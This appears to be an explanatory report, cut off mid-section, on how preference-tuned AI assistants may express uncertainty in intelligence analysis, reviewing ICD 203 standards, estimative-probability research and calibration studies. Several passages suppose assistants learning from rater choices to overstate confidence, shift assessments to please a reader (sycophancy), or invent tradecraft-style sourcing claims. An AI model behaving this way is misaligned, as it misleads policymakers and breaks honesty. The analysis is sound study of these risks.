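# Preference-Tuned AI Assistants and the Expression of Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis

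## How assistants are trained and what intelligence standards require

An AI assistant is a large language model trained to answer requests in conversation or carry out tasks. Part of this training, called preference tuning, uses judgments from people, or from models used in their place, about which of several answers is better.

Intelligence analysts tell governments what is happening abroad and what may happen next. Their profession's rules, known as analytic tradecraft, require them to describe their sources, state how probable a judgment is and how well founded it is, and weigh other explanations of the same evidence. Text that an analyst drafts with a preference-tuned assistant has to meet the same rules.

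Someone who compares two answers about a foreign crisis usually cannot check either one against later events, so they have to judge by the text alone. If people tend to prefer the answer that sounds surer or agrees with them, training on their choices could produce assistants that overstate what the evidence supports. It could also produce assistants that change an assessment to suit the reader's views or wishes rather than the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy.

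None of this follows from preference tuning alone, since people can prefer candid answers and developers can ask them to. Tradecraft standards also do not require analysts to sound unsure, so a firm answer from an assistant may be good analysis.

### Preference tuning in outline

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Preference tuning comes afterwards. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it runs roughly like this:

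1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, for instance "Will State A invade its neighbour within 30 days?"
2. A person, the rater, reads the answers and marks the better one. Developers collect large numbers of these comparisons, on every sort of request.
3. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons. It gives any answer a score, and a standard statistical formula sets the scores so that the answers raters chose tend to come out above the ones they rejected.
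4. The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable.

Some developers have a model make the comparisons using written principles, and some methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

In RLHF, raters read only a small share of the answers that the assistant produces in training, and the reward model scores the rest. A slight preference among raters can therefore influence the assistant consistently throughout training. If raters picked the firmer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, the reward model could learn to score firm answers higher, and training would then teach the assistant to write firmly whatever the evidence. If raters instead favoured answers that clearly stated what was unknown, training would encourage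 the assistant to write that way.

Forecasts are difficult to train this way because a rater can check arithmetic immediately but must wait 30 days for the answer about State A. Developers also train assistants on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and could in principle use past crises with known outcomes in the same way. An ordinary comparison of two draft assessments includes no such check.

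### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose an assistant gives each of 100 claims a probability of 70 percent. If about 70 prove true, the assistant is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, it is overconfident, and if 90 do, it is underconfident. Someone who writes "will" for every claim has in effect given each a probability of 100 percent, so if 30 prove false, all 30 are errors.

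A single outcome cannot show whether a 70 percent forecast was well calibrated. If the event does not happen, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because about three in ten events forecast at 70 percent should not happen. To measure calibration, researchers need many forecasts, each in a form they can count. Estimative words are words that express a probability, such as "likely" or "remote", and researchers can count them only when a scale ties them to numbers.

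A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative. If 20 out of 100 border crises end in invasion, a forecaster who gives each crisis a 20 percent chance of invasion is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell the dangerous crises from the rest. Decision-makers want probabilities that match outcomes and also distinguish one case from another.

### The text of ICD 203

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies and offices. James Clapper, then the director, signed it in January 2015 to replace a 2007 version.

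The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces the standards to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Zulauf, a former analytic ombuds, identifies the act's provisions on analysis in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. They require the director to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis and that finished products follow proper tradecraft. They also create the ombuds, an official to whom analysts can take concerns about bias or political pressure.

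The directive sets five broad standards: analysis has to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards, which contain most of the detail. ODNI uses "should" for most of the nine and "must" for only a few points. Analysts also apply them according to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, so a two-line answer in a crisis need not include everything a long estimate does. Analysts and the heads of their agencies are responsible for meeting the standards. An assistant has no such duty, so its draft breaks a standard only in the sense that an analyst would break one by passing it on unchanged.

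The tradecraft standards begin with sources. Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe anything that affects their quality, including the age of the information, whether the source had direct access, the source's possible motives or biases, and possible deception by an adversary. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole and to note which matter most. Federal News Network reported that a separate December 2024 standard also requires agencies to follow common rules for citing public and commercial data, including services that run on AI.

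For major judgments, analysts should convey both the likelihood of the event and their confidence in the basis for the judgment, and they should explain what makes the judgment uncertain. To express likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms, each with seven steps. ODNI discourages mixing the two sets, and analysts who mix them must note that the terms mean the same probability. British analysts have a similar scale, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

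| ICD 203 terms | Percent | UK yardstick | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5 | remote chance | 0–5 |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20 | highly unlikely | 10–20 |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45 | unlikely | 25–35 |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55 | realistic possibility | 40 to under 50 |
| likely; probable | 55–80 | likely or probable | 55–75 |
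| very likely; highly probable | 80–95 | highly likely | 80–90 |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99 | almost certain | 95–100 |

The American bands touch at the edges, but the British ones have gaps between them, so an analyst whose judgment falls in a gap has to choose the band above or below it. The terms also differ in places. For example, an event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American scale excludes 0 and 100 percent, so it has no term for an event that is certain to happen.

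The strictest rule in this part bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that State A is likely to invade" breaks the rule. A hurried reader of that sentence may remember "high" and forget "likely".

Analysts should also distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. For example, satellite images of bridging equipment near a river are information. The belief that State A would bring up such equipment only for a crossing is an assumption, and the conclusion that it is preparing to cross is a judgment. When a judgment depends on an assumption, the analyst should say so and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong.

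Analysis of alternatives is the systematic weighing of other hypotheses that could explain the evidence or describe what comes next. ODNI emphasizes it most when uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have grave effects. The analyst should discuss an alternative's assumptions, likelihood or implications, and should list indicators, which are observable signs that would make the alternative more or less probable. Other standards cover changes in a judgment since earlier products and the use of charts and maps where they help.

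One of ODNI's five broad standards requires analysis to be independent of its audience. Analysts must not distort an assessment to advocate for a particular audience, agenda or policy, or let a preference for a policy influence their judgment. Sycophancy would violate this standard. Analysts can still suit the topic, length and technical level to a defence minister and leave out what the minister already knows, but the probability they give for an invasion must not depend on whether the minister hopes for war.

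### What the directive asks for besides caution

A plain answer from an assistant is not necessarily bad tradecraft, because the directive covers clarity as well as uncertainty. ODNI wants a clear main message up front, unambiguous language, and attention to what the customer needs, including the implications of a judgment and opportunities for action. Under the standard on accuracy, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to lower the risk of being wrong, and they should be as precise as they can about the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect.

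The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, from May 2026, complains that relevance to the decision-maker comes only fifth among the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so analysts may think it a minor concern. An item's place in a list is weak evidence of its importance, but the complaint shows that people inside the profession also worry about analysis that nobody can use.

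A preference for clear, useful answers is therefore compatible with ICD 203, and a rater who marks down a rambling reply may be enforcing it. The standards also count against a draft that uses hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, to avoid a definite judgment. Almost nothing State A does could disprove the statement "State A could possibly take some form of military action", which may sound careful but includes no term from the scale, no date and no definite event.

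A test of an assistant's tradecraft should therefore check whether a reader can identify the probability of a judgment, the evidence behind it and the rival explanations, and whether these match the information the assistant had. Counting hedges and calling the total "caution" would not measure this.

### Likelihood, analytic confidence and stated confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event or development is. Analytic confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support a judgment, and analysts usually grade it high, moderate or low.

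Two estimates can give the same likelihood with very different amounts of evidence behind them. If an urn is known to hold exactly 70 red balls in 100, the chance of drawing red is 70 percent, and further draws (putting the ball back each time) would not change that figure. If the urn's contents are unknown and someone has drawn ten balls, seven of them red, a rough estimate is again 70 percent. But ten more draws would lower that estimate to 50 percent if three were red, or raise it to 85 percent if all ten were. A policymaker deciding whether to act now or wait for better intelligence would want to know how much new evidence could change the analyst's estimate.

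In practice, agencies have had great difficulty keeping the two separate. The fullest public criticism is in a paper from the National Intelligence University, which was then the intelligence agencies' own college. ODNI (2024) released the paper in a freedom-of-information case, but the research for it ended in April 2019. According to the paper, the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to indicate a level of confidence but never defined the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deception.

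The Defense Intelligence Agency tried to fix this in 1976 by using percentages for a judgment's probability and letters for the analyst's confidence in the source material, but then dropped the scheme. In 2013, after complaints from senior readers, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance to put probability and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 directive included this rule. According to the university's paper, confusion persisted, and agencies were still issuing new explanatory notes in December 2018. The 2015 directive lists possible bases for confidence, including logic, the quantity and quality of sources, and the analyst's grasp of the topic, but it gives no criteria for distinguishing high confidence from moderate.

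According to the paper that ODNI released, probability and confidence are probably not fully separable, because much the same factors affect both. In its example of Sylvania attacking Freedonia, it is plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade tomorrow, but nonsense to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. I think this holds for most cases of this kind, because evidence too thin to trust is rarely strong enough to justify a 95 percent probability of invasion.

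They also observe that most products appear to default to "moderate", though this is an impression rather than a count. If they are right, the word carries little information even when people write it, and an assistant that puts "moderate confidence" under every judgment would be reproducing a human habit.

Machine-learning researchers use "confidence" differently, usually to mean the probability that a model's answer is correct. Stated confidence is the assistant's own estimate of that probability, given in words or numbers. On a yes-or-no question about the future, it converts directly into likelihood. An assistant that answers "yes, State A will invade" with 70 percent confidence has put the likelihood of invasion at 70 percent. If it answers "no" with 80 percent confidence, it has put that likelihood at 20 percent. On a question of fact, such as how many brigades are at the border, there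 is no event to forecast, so stated confidence is only the probability that the number is right.

The figure does not show how much evidence supports it in either case. An analyst who reads "confidence: 70 percent" in an assistant's reply and writes "moderate confidence" in a product has substituted one quantity for another, though the two seem to match. Researchers face a related problem. They can score stated confidence against outcomes, but they can assess "moderate confidence" only by asking whether it fits the sources and reasoning, because no outcome makes it true or false. That assessment would require agreed criteria, and the university's paper found no such criteria.

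### The directive and the ombuds in 2025 and 2026

The public record shows no sign that ODNI rewrote the tradecraft standards in these two years. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included ICD 203 in April 2026. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an outside list, dated the directive to January 2015 and showed no later revision. But that list leaves out earlier amendments, so the lack of a later entry is weak evidence. Those amendments were administrative. One put the ombuds at the head of a network of similar officials across the agencies, and another made training in the standards annual.

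The rules surrounding ICD 203 address AI more than the directive itself does. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, issued in January 2025, leaves the question of analytic bias to ICD 203 and its guidance. ODNI's *Transparency*, an undated page of the office's achievements, later listed updated guidance on analytic standards, meant to keep analysis rigorous when AI enters "processes and products". The entry does not link to the guidance, and it is unclear whether the new text changes how anyone should judge a draft that an assistant helped to write.

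The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) added duties related to the standards. The official responsible for analytic integrity must survey intelligence staff on objectivity every year. Five agencies and offices, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must also run their own surveys for two years, with questions on perceived bias and on whether staff took their concerns to an ombuds. Training in ICD 203 must be a separate course that covers how to report a problem, and a yearly report must list each product that was the subject of a complaint to the ombuds or a similar official.

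Another bill would write ICD 203 into law for products that draw on all types of source, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends passing it. The bill would also have the intelligence community's chief AI officer review the policies for labelling information that AI has generated or modified.

For the ombuds, the argument is about independence. Under ICD 203, the ombuds is a senior executive who holds no other position in ODNI, reports to the deputy director for mission integration and otherwise operates independently. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the ombuds advises the director on objectivity, counsels analysts in confidence and surveys them. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, objects in *What They Want to Hear* that an official inside ODNI reports up the same chain that political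 pressure may come from, and that the director can rewrite the directive at will. Curlee proposes a reporting line to Congress and protections like those of an inspector general. Also in July 2026, *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reported that the acting director, Bill Pulte, had dismissed the head of mission integration, the part of ODNI to which the ombuds answers. ODNI's *Leadership* page lists Jay Clayton as the new director from 3 August.

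Both sides in this dispute appeal to the same standards. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products for poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. Curlee sees those retractions as an example of leaders using the directive as a pretext. The dispute is relevant to any comparison between assistants and human analysts because analysts also write for readers who want a particular answer, and some of those readers can end an analyst's career.

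### The border example

An invented case helps to fix these rules. Three intelligence reports describe military preparations by State A near the frontier with its neighbour, and a policymaker asks whether an invasion will follow within 30 days. The flat draft is one sentence long:

> State A will invade within 30 days.

The other draft follows ICD 203:

> State A is likely to invade its neighbour within 30 days; we put the probability at about 70 percent. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Three reports describe preparations for an attack, but two of them come from the same source. The main alternative is a coercive exercise, in which State A masses troops to win concessions but does not cross the border.

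Agencies mark real products against the standards with an ODNI rating scale that is not public. According to van Gelder, who took part in the SWARM Project's research on evaluating intelligence analysis, raters grade each product from poor to excellent on most standards and explain the grades in comments. The marks below are in words because a single number would hide the point of the comparison.

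| Standard | Flat draft | Draft that follows ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Absent | Number of reports and their overlap; nothing on the sources' access or record |
| Likelihood | "Will", a word above the top of the scale | "Likely", with a figure inside the 55–80 band |
| Analytic confidence | Absent | "Moderate", in a sentence of its own |
| Information and judgment | A judgment in the form of a fact | Reports and judgment in separate sentences |
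| Alternatives | Absent | One, without a probability or indicators |
| Clear message up front | Met | Met |
| Customer relevance | Answers the question; no implications | Answers the question; no implications |
| Avoiding hard judgments | No | No |
| Independence from the audience | Impossible to tell | Impossible to tell |

The flat draft has merit because it answers the question, names a date and risks being wrong. If the evidence left almost no room for doubt, changing "will" to "almost certainly will" and adding a line on the sources would fix most of its problems. On the evidence in this case, however, it overstates the likelihood by about 30 percentage points and conceals a weakness that the policymaker would want to know about. Two of the three reports come from the same source, so there are at most two independent sources, and if the shared source is mistaken or lying, both of its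 reports are unreliable.

The longer draft is better but still incomplete. Its figure of 70 percent leaves 30 percent for all other outcomes, and State A might invade on day 40 or cancel the operation as well as stage a coercive exercise. A stronger version would give the exercise its own probability and name signs that could distinguish it from an attack, such as field hospitals and stocks of blood, which an army planning only to frighten its neighbour has less reason to bring forward. It would also name the most important assumption and explain what an invasion would mean for the reader's own country. The word "moderate" is vague in the way the university's authors criticize, although the sentence about the shared source at least gives a reason for choosing it.

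The table also doesn't show which draft will prove right. If State A invades, the flat draft will look prescient and the other a little timid. But a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether events the writer gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

Independence gets no mark because it cannot be judged from a single text. The figure of 70 percent might be an honest reading of the reports, or the writer might have raised it from 50 percent to please a reader who expects war. Testing this would require giving the same analyst or assistant the same reports but a different intended reader, then checking whether the figure changes.

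The other rows have a related problem. Raters in the SWARM research said that the rating scale encouraged box-ticking. Van Gelder explains that a tired rater may give credit for signs that a writer has separated assumptions from judgments without asking whether the separation is right. The SWARM researchers also found that individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but that combining three independent ratings brought agreement to a reasonable level. Box-ticking is a particular hazard with assistants, which can produce the phrases of good tradecraft on request. The sentence "Two of the three come from the same source" is valuable if somebody has traced the reports but harmful if the assistant made it up, and a rater can tell which only by going back to the three reports.

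## Experiments on how people read and judge expressions of uncertainty

The longer draft in the border example puts a percentage next to "likely" because writers and readers often have different probabilities in mind for the same word. American analysts learned this in 1951, as Sherman Kent described first-hand in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent had helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, whose board reviewed the government's most authoritative assessments.

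### Kent's table and the first survey

In March 1951 the office issued an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the Policy Planning head, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they approved the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

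Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence in most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". The table covers only likelihood, and according to the paper that ODNI released, Kent's essay does not discuss analytic confidence.

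Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reports a survey answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They gave each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus on an expression when at least 70 percent of the answers were within 10 percentage points of the most common one and fewer than a fifth of the respondents refused to give it a number. Only 16 of the 41 expressions met both conditions.

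| Expression | Kent's table (percent) | Most common reading in Wark's survey, analysts / policy officers | Share within 10 points of it, analysts / policy officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | – | 100 / 100 | 91% / 91% |
| Almost certain(ly) | 93, give or take about 6 | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| Probable, probably | 75, give or take about 12 | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| Chances about even | 50, give or take about 10 | – | – |
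| Serious possibility | Banned | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |
| Probably not | 30, give or take about 10 | 20 / 20 | 85% / 76% |
| Almost certainly not | 7, give or take about 5 | – | – |

The flat draft in the border example says that State A "will" invade, and nine in ten of these readers took that word to mean a probability of 90 percent or more. They usually took "almost certainly" to mean about 90 percent, which is below the band that ICD 203 now gives it. An analyst therefore has no word that reliably conveys 97 percent. For lower probabilities, Kent noticed that calling an important event with a 30 percent chance "improbable" sounds more dismissive than the writer intends.

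Wark distributed the questionnaire informally, and people who disliked putting numbers on words may not have returned it. The survey is still unusual because it reached people who read intelligence for a living. Wark found that policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts.

Kent never got the intelligence agencies as a whole to adopt the table. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on foreign affairs could convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent agreed with them that many readers are also poets and will miss a carefully chosen probability. He was harder on analysts who use phrases that sound definite but commit them to nothing, among which he counted "serious possibility", and this evasion worried him more than overclaiming did.

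Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, a vague phrase may have contributed to the disaster at the Bay of Pigs, in Cuba. Military planners put the landing's odds of success at about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in a written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

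### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in some of its products. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) takes its title from Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that year and thought analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could. Under General Daniel Graham, who had once worked for Kent, the agency had already printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates and kept strictly to its vocabulary. The strongest pressure to use numbers came from a reader, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, who had repeatedly complained about vague language.

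Each judgment in the trial carried a percentage, and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of its notices, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the information and the agency's judgment. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976 the agency dropped the letters but extended the percentages to all major judgments in its notices. It kept using them until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that.

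Marchio found no document that explains why the practice ended. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that analysts could usefully express uncertainty in explicit terms. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. One analyst who wrote the notices recalled that training was sometimes poor and that nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments came true. Without such a record, neither the agency nor its readers could tell whether the percentages were well calibrated.

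The survey is mild evidence against the idea that officials punish explicit uncertainty. But only 17 percent of those asked replied, and people who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 consumers and producers of intelligence found them mostly content with words like "probably", though they admitted that such words mean different things to different readers. None of them mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow.

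### What readers take the words to mean

By 1977, analysts at NATO had also tested the vocabulary on military readers. They wrote sentences that differed only in the expression of probability, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and asked 23 officers what percentage they would assign to each if they read it in an intelligence article. The officers ranged from squadron leader to lieutenant general and regularly read such articles. They largely agreed on "better than even", but their readings of most other phrases varied enormously, and many fell outside Kent's ranges although the officers knew his scale. The sample is too small to measure the spread precisely, but it shows that rank and experience do not prevent it.

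Later researchers studied climate reports, which have a similar problem and a much larger audience. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent and "likely" as one above 66 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 13 sentences, most of them from an IPCC report, to 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60 percent of them students. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself.

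When the sentence contained no numbers, 53 percent of the participants' best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions. Including a numerical range in the sentence reduced this to 41 percent, while access to the table helped only slightly. The errors were toward the middle of the scale. For example, a quarter of the participants read "very likely" as less than 70 percent. The panel defines "very unlikely" as below 10 percent, but the median reading was 33 percent without numbers and 17 percent with them.

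This pull toward the middle also appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarized a survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers took the statements to be closer to 50 percent than the scientists had intended. Readers therefore tend to take "very likely" to mean something less probable than the writer meant. Giving a number would solve this problem without exaggeration, but a writer who knows about it may be tempted to choose a stronger word than the evidence supports.

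Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran the closest test of the American directive. They gave 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian, eight statements from published American intelligence reports. One group saw only the probability words. The others also saw the ICD 203 range, either in brackets after the word, in a box that appeared when they hovered over it, or in a table behind a link. Everyone then gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant.

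| Format | Average overlap with the ICD 203 range | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Box on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link ever clicked it, and those who did clicked it for about two of the eight statements. A scale at the back of a product, or in a separate directive, therefore does little to help a reader in a hurry.

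The overlap figures understate how closely readers' interpretations agree with the directive. Suppose someone reads "likely" as 60 to 70 percent. That range lies wholly within the directive's band of 55 to 80, but it scores only 40 percent because it covers 10 of the band's 25 points. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the data with a more lenient measure, because defenders of current practice could otherwise dismiss the findings. The best estimates in the last column avoid this problem, and they also support putting numbers in the text.

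In these statements, people read the extreme terms as milder than the directive intends, as in the climate studies, but they read "likely" and "unlikely" as somewhat stronger. Their average best estimate for "likely" was 73 percent, close to the 70 percent in the border example. The average reader would therefore have understood the word alone roughly as intended, but the many readers whose estimates were far from the average would not have.

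In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared probabilities expressed as words, numbers or both. Both formats with numbers produced better agreement between senders and receivers than words alone, but combining words and numbers had no advantage over numbers alone. Keeping the words would need some other justification, such as the comfort of the people who write them.

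Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of expressions for uncertainty, leave out some of the standard ones, and may use others in ways that the standards do not intend. A large body of human intelligence writing therefore uses the same words with different meanings, and an assistant that imitates it well will do the same.

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested ordinary readers and a smaller group of intelligence analysts, and found that both tended to conflate likelihood with analytic confidence. ICD 203 requires analysts to state the two in separate sentences, but this may not be enough to make readers treat them as separate quantities.

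### Whether human analysts overclaim

Much of the worry about assistants assumes that overconfidence is the usual failing in intelligence work. To check this for human analysts, researchers need real forecasts with numerical probabilities, which a Canadian intelligence unit supplied. Wintle and colleagues recount that Alan Barnes promoted the use of numbers there between 2004 and 2011, so that "very unlikely", for example, appeared with "1/10" beside it. Analysts resisted at first, partly because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but grew used to them.

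*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 of an intelligence unit's forecasts with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would occur from events that would not, and their probabilities matched outcomes closely. Their main error was underconfidence. Few forecasts lay between 40 and 60 percent, so the analysts did not achieve this accuracy by keeping their estimates near even odds.

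The researchers wrote in Policy Options that the underconfidence was unsurprising, because people who are right most of the time have little room to be overconfident. They had not expected it to be greater on harder forecasts, where psychologists usually find the reverse. They also showed that an agency could correct the error by remapping the numbers. For instance, if events that analysts rated 75 percent likely happened 90 percent of the time, an editor could change 75 to 90.

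*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found the same pattern in a larger set of forecasts, and easy topics did not explain it. The researchers took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could translate 2,013 of them into numbers. Those were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. The other 1,609, or 44 percent, were too vague to translate, so they could not be judged overconfident or underconfident. Such studies leave out these vague forecasts, which may be the most harmful kind.

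If these forecasts are typical, the standard advice to beware of overconfidence could make assessments worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* makes this argument about analysts' training, which warns against overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. Analysts who follow this advice may add doubt whether or not the evidence calls for it, and leave decision-makers with less information. An assistant that nudged an underconfident analyst toward firmer numbers could therefore improve the assessment, up to a point.

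But *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among national security officials. Both findings can be true. Friedman surveyed individuals, many of whom read intelligence but do not write it, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists who knew their editor wanted numbers. Review and practice with numbers may explain some of the difference, though neither study was designed to test that. The comparison suggests that an assistant's unreviewed draft and a reviewed report could err in opposite directions, and that an already overconfident policymaker may not notice an overconfident draft.

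### Whether readers reward confidence

Preference tuning would favour overstatement if the people comparing answers preferred overstated ones. People treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed participants two imaginary financial advisers' forecasts of whether various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, fairly well-calibrated probabilities, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser more knowledgeable.

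Trusting advisers who sound confident is often sensible, because people who know a subject usually have reason to be surer. But it can mislead people when an adviser faces no consequences for being wrong, as when nobody checks the adviser's forecasts.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argued that earlier work had conflated dislike of advisers who seem unsure with dislike of advice that presents events as uncertain. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

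This evidence suggests that "there is about a 70 percent chance that State A will invade" would do little harm to a writer's credibility, while "I'm not sure, but I think State A will invade" would do more. This is encouraging for ICD 203, which calls for the first kind of sentence. It is less clear how readers would react to "we have low confidence in this judgment". The directive requires such a statement where the sources are weak, but it sounds rather like an adviser admitting to being unsure.

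The newer studies do not overturn Price and Stone's result, however. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave numerical probabilities, and participants preferred the one whose numbers were too extreme. A reader may be content with percentages and still prefer 90 to 70. An assistant trained on that reader's choices could learn to supply the percentages and estimative words that tradecraft requires but set them too high. Its drafts would appear to follow the standards, and reviewers could find the error only by comparing the drafts with outcomes or with the underlying reports.

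Experiments on public statistics also find that people respond differently to uncertainty stated in words and in numbers. In one study in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), about 1,100 people read a short text containing a figure, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it whether it was given in words or numbers. Across the paper's experiments, trust in the figures and their authors fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) found a sharper contrast. Among people who read a figure about the present, the average rating of how uncertain it seemed was 4.54 with a verbal statement of uncertainty, 3.70 with a numerical range, and 3.72 with no uncertainty stated.

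Communicators who fear losing trust may find this result reassuring, but readers who rated the range no more uncertain than a single figure may not have registered the uncertainty it expressed. Numbers can state uncertainty precisely without making readers feel less certain. That would serve policymakers poorly, because they have to plan for the 30 percent chance that an event won't happen as well as the 70 percent chance that it will.

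None of these studies used senior officials. Students and online volunteers are good enough for comparing formats, because researchers assign them at random and can recruit enough of them to detect modest effects. Findings about how they interpret the words also seem to apply to officials, since Wark's policy officers and the NATO officers disagreed about meanings much as the public does. Their preferences among advisers are a weaker guide to what officials would prefer. Unlike an online participant rating an invented adviser, a minister knows the agency's record, can question the briefer, may have a policy that depends on the answer, and will hear from the same people again.

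The limited evidence on whether officials want analysts to express uncertainty is mixed. Kent complained that readers would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" as an answer. They asked what analysts were paid for, or threatened to get the estimate from people who knew less. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA in the early 1970s, accepted that his agency had failed to acknowledge uncertainty but added that readers are seldom grateful when analysts do so. In documents that Marchio collected, however, Pentagon officials ask analysts to acknowledge more uncertainty. One wrote in 1974 that readers were uneasy about the many unqualified conclusions they received and wanted a well-defined statement of the uncertainty wherever the evidence could not settle a question. These are complaints and recollections from people with an interest in the matter, and nobody seems to have run an experiment giving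 senior officials the same assessment at different levels of confidence.

### Readers of assistants' answers

In a few experiments, people had to act on uncertain answers from an assistant. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 participants to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. The search engine's answers either showed no uncertainty or expressed it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

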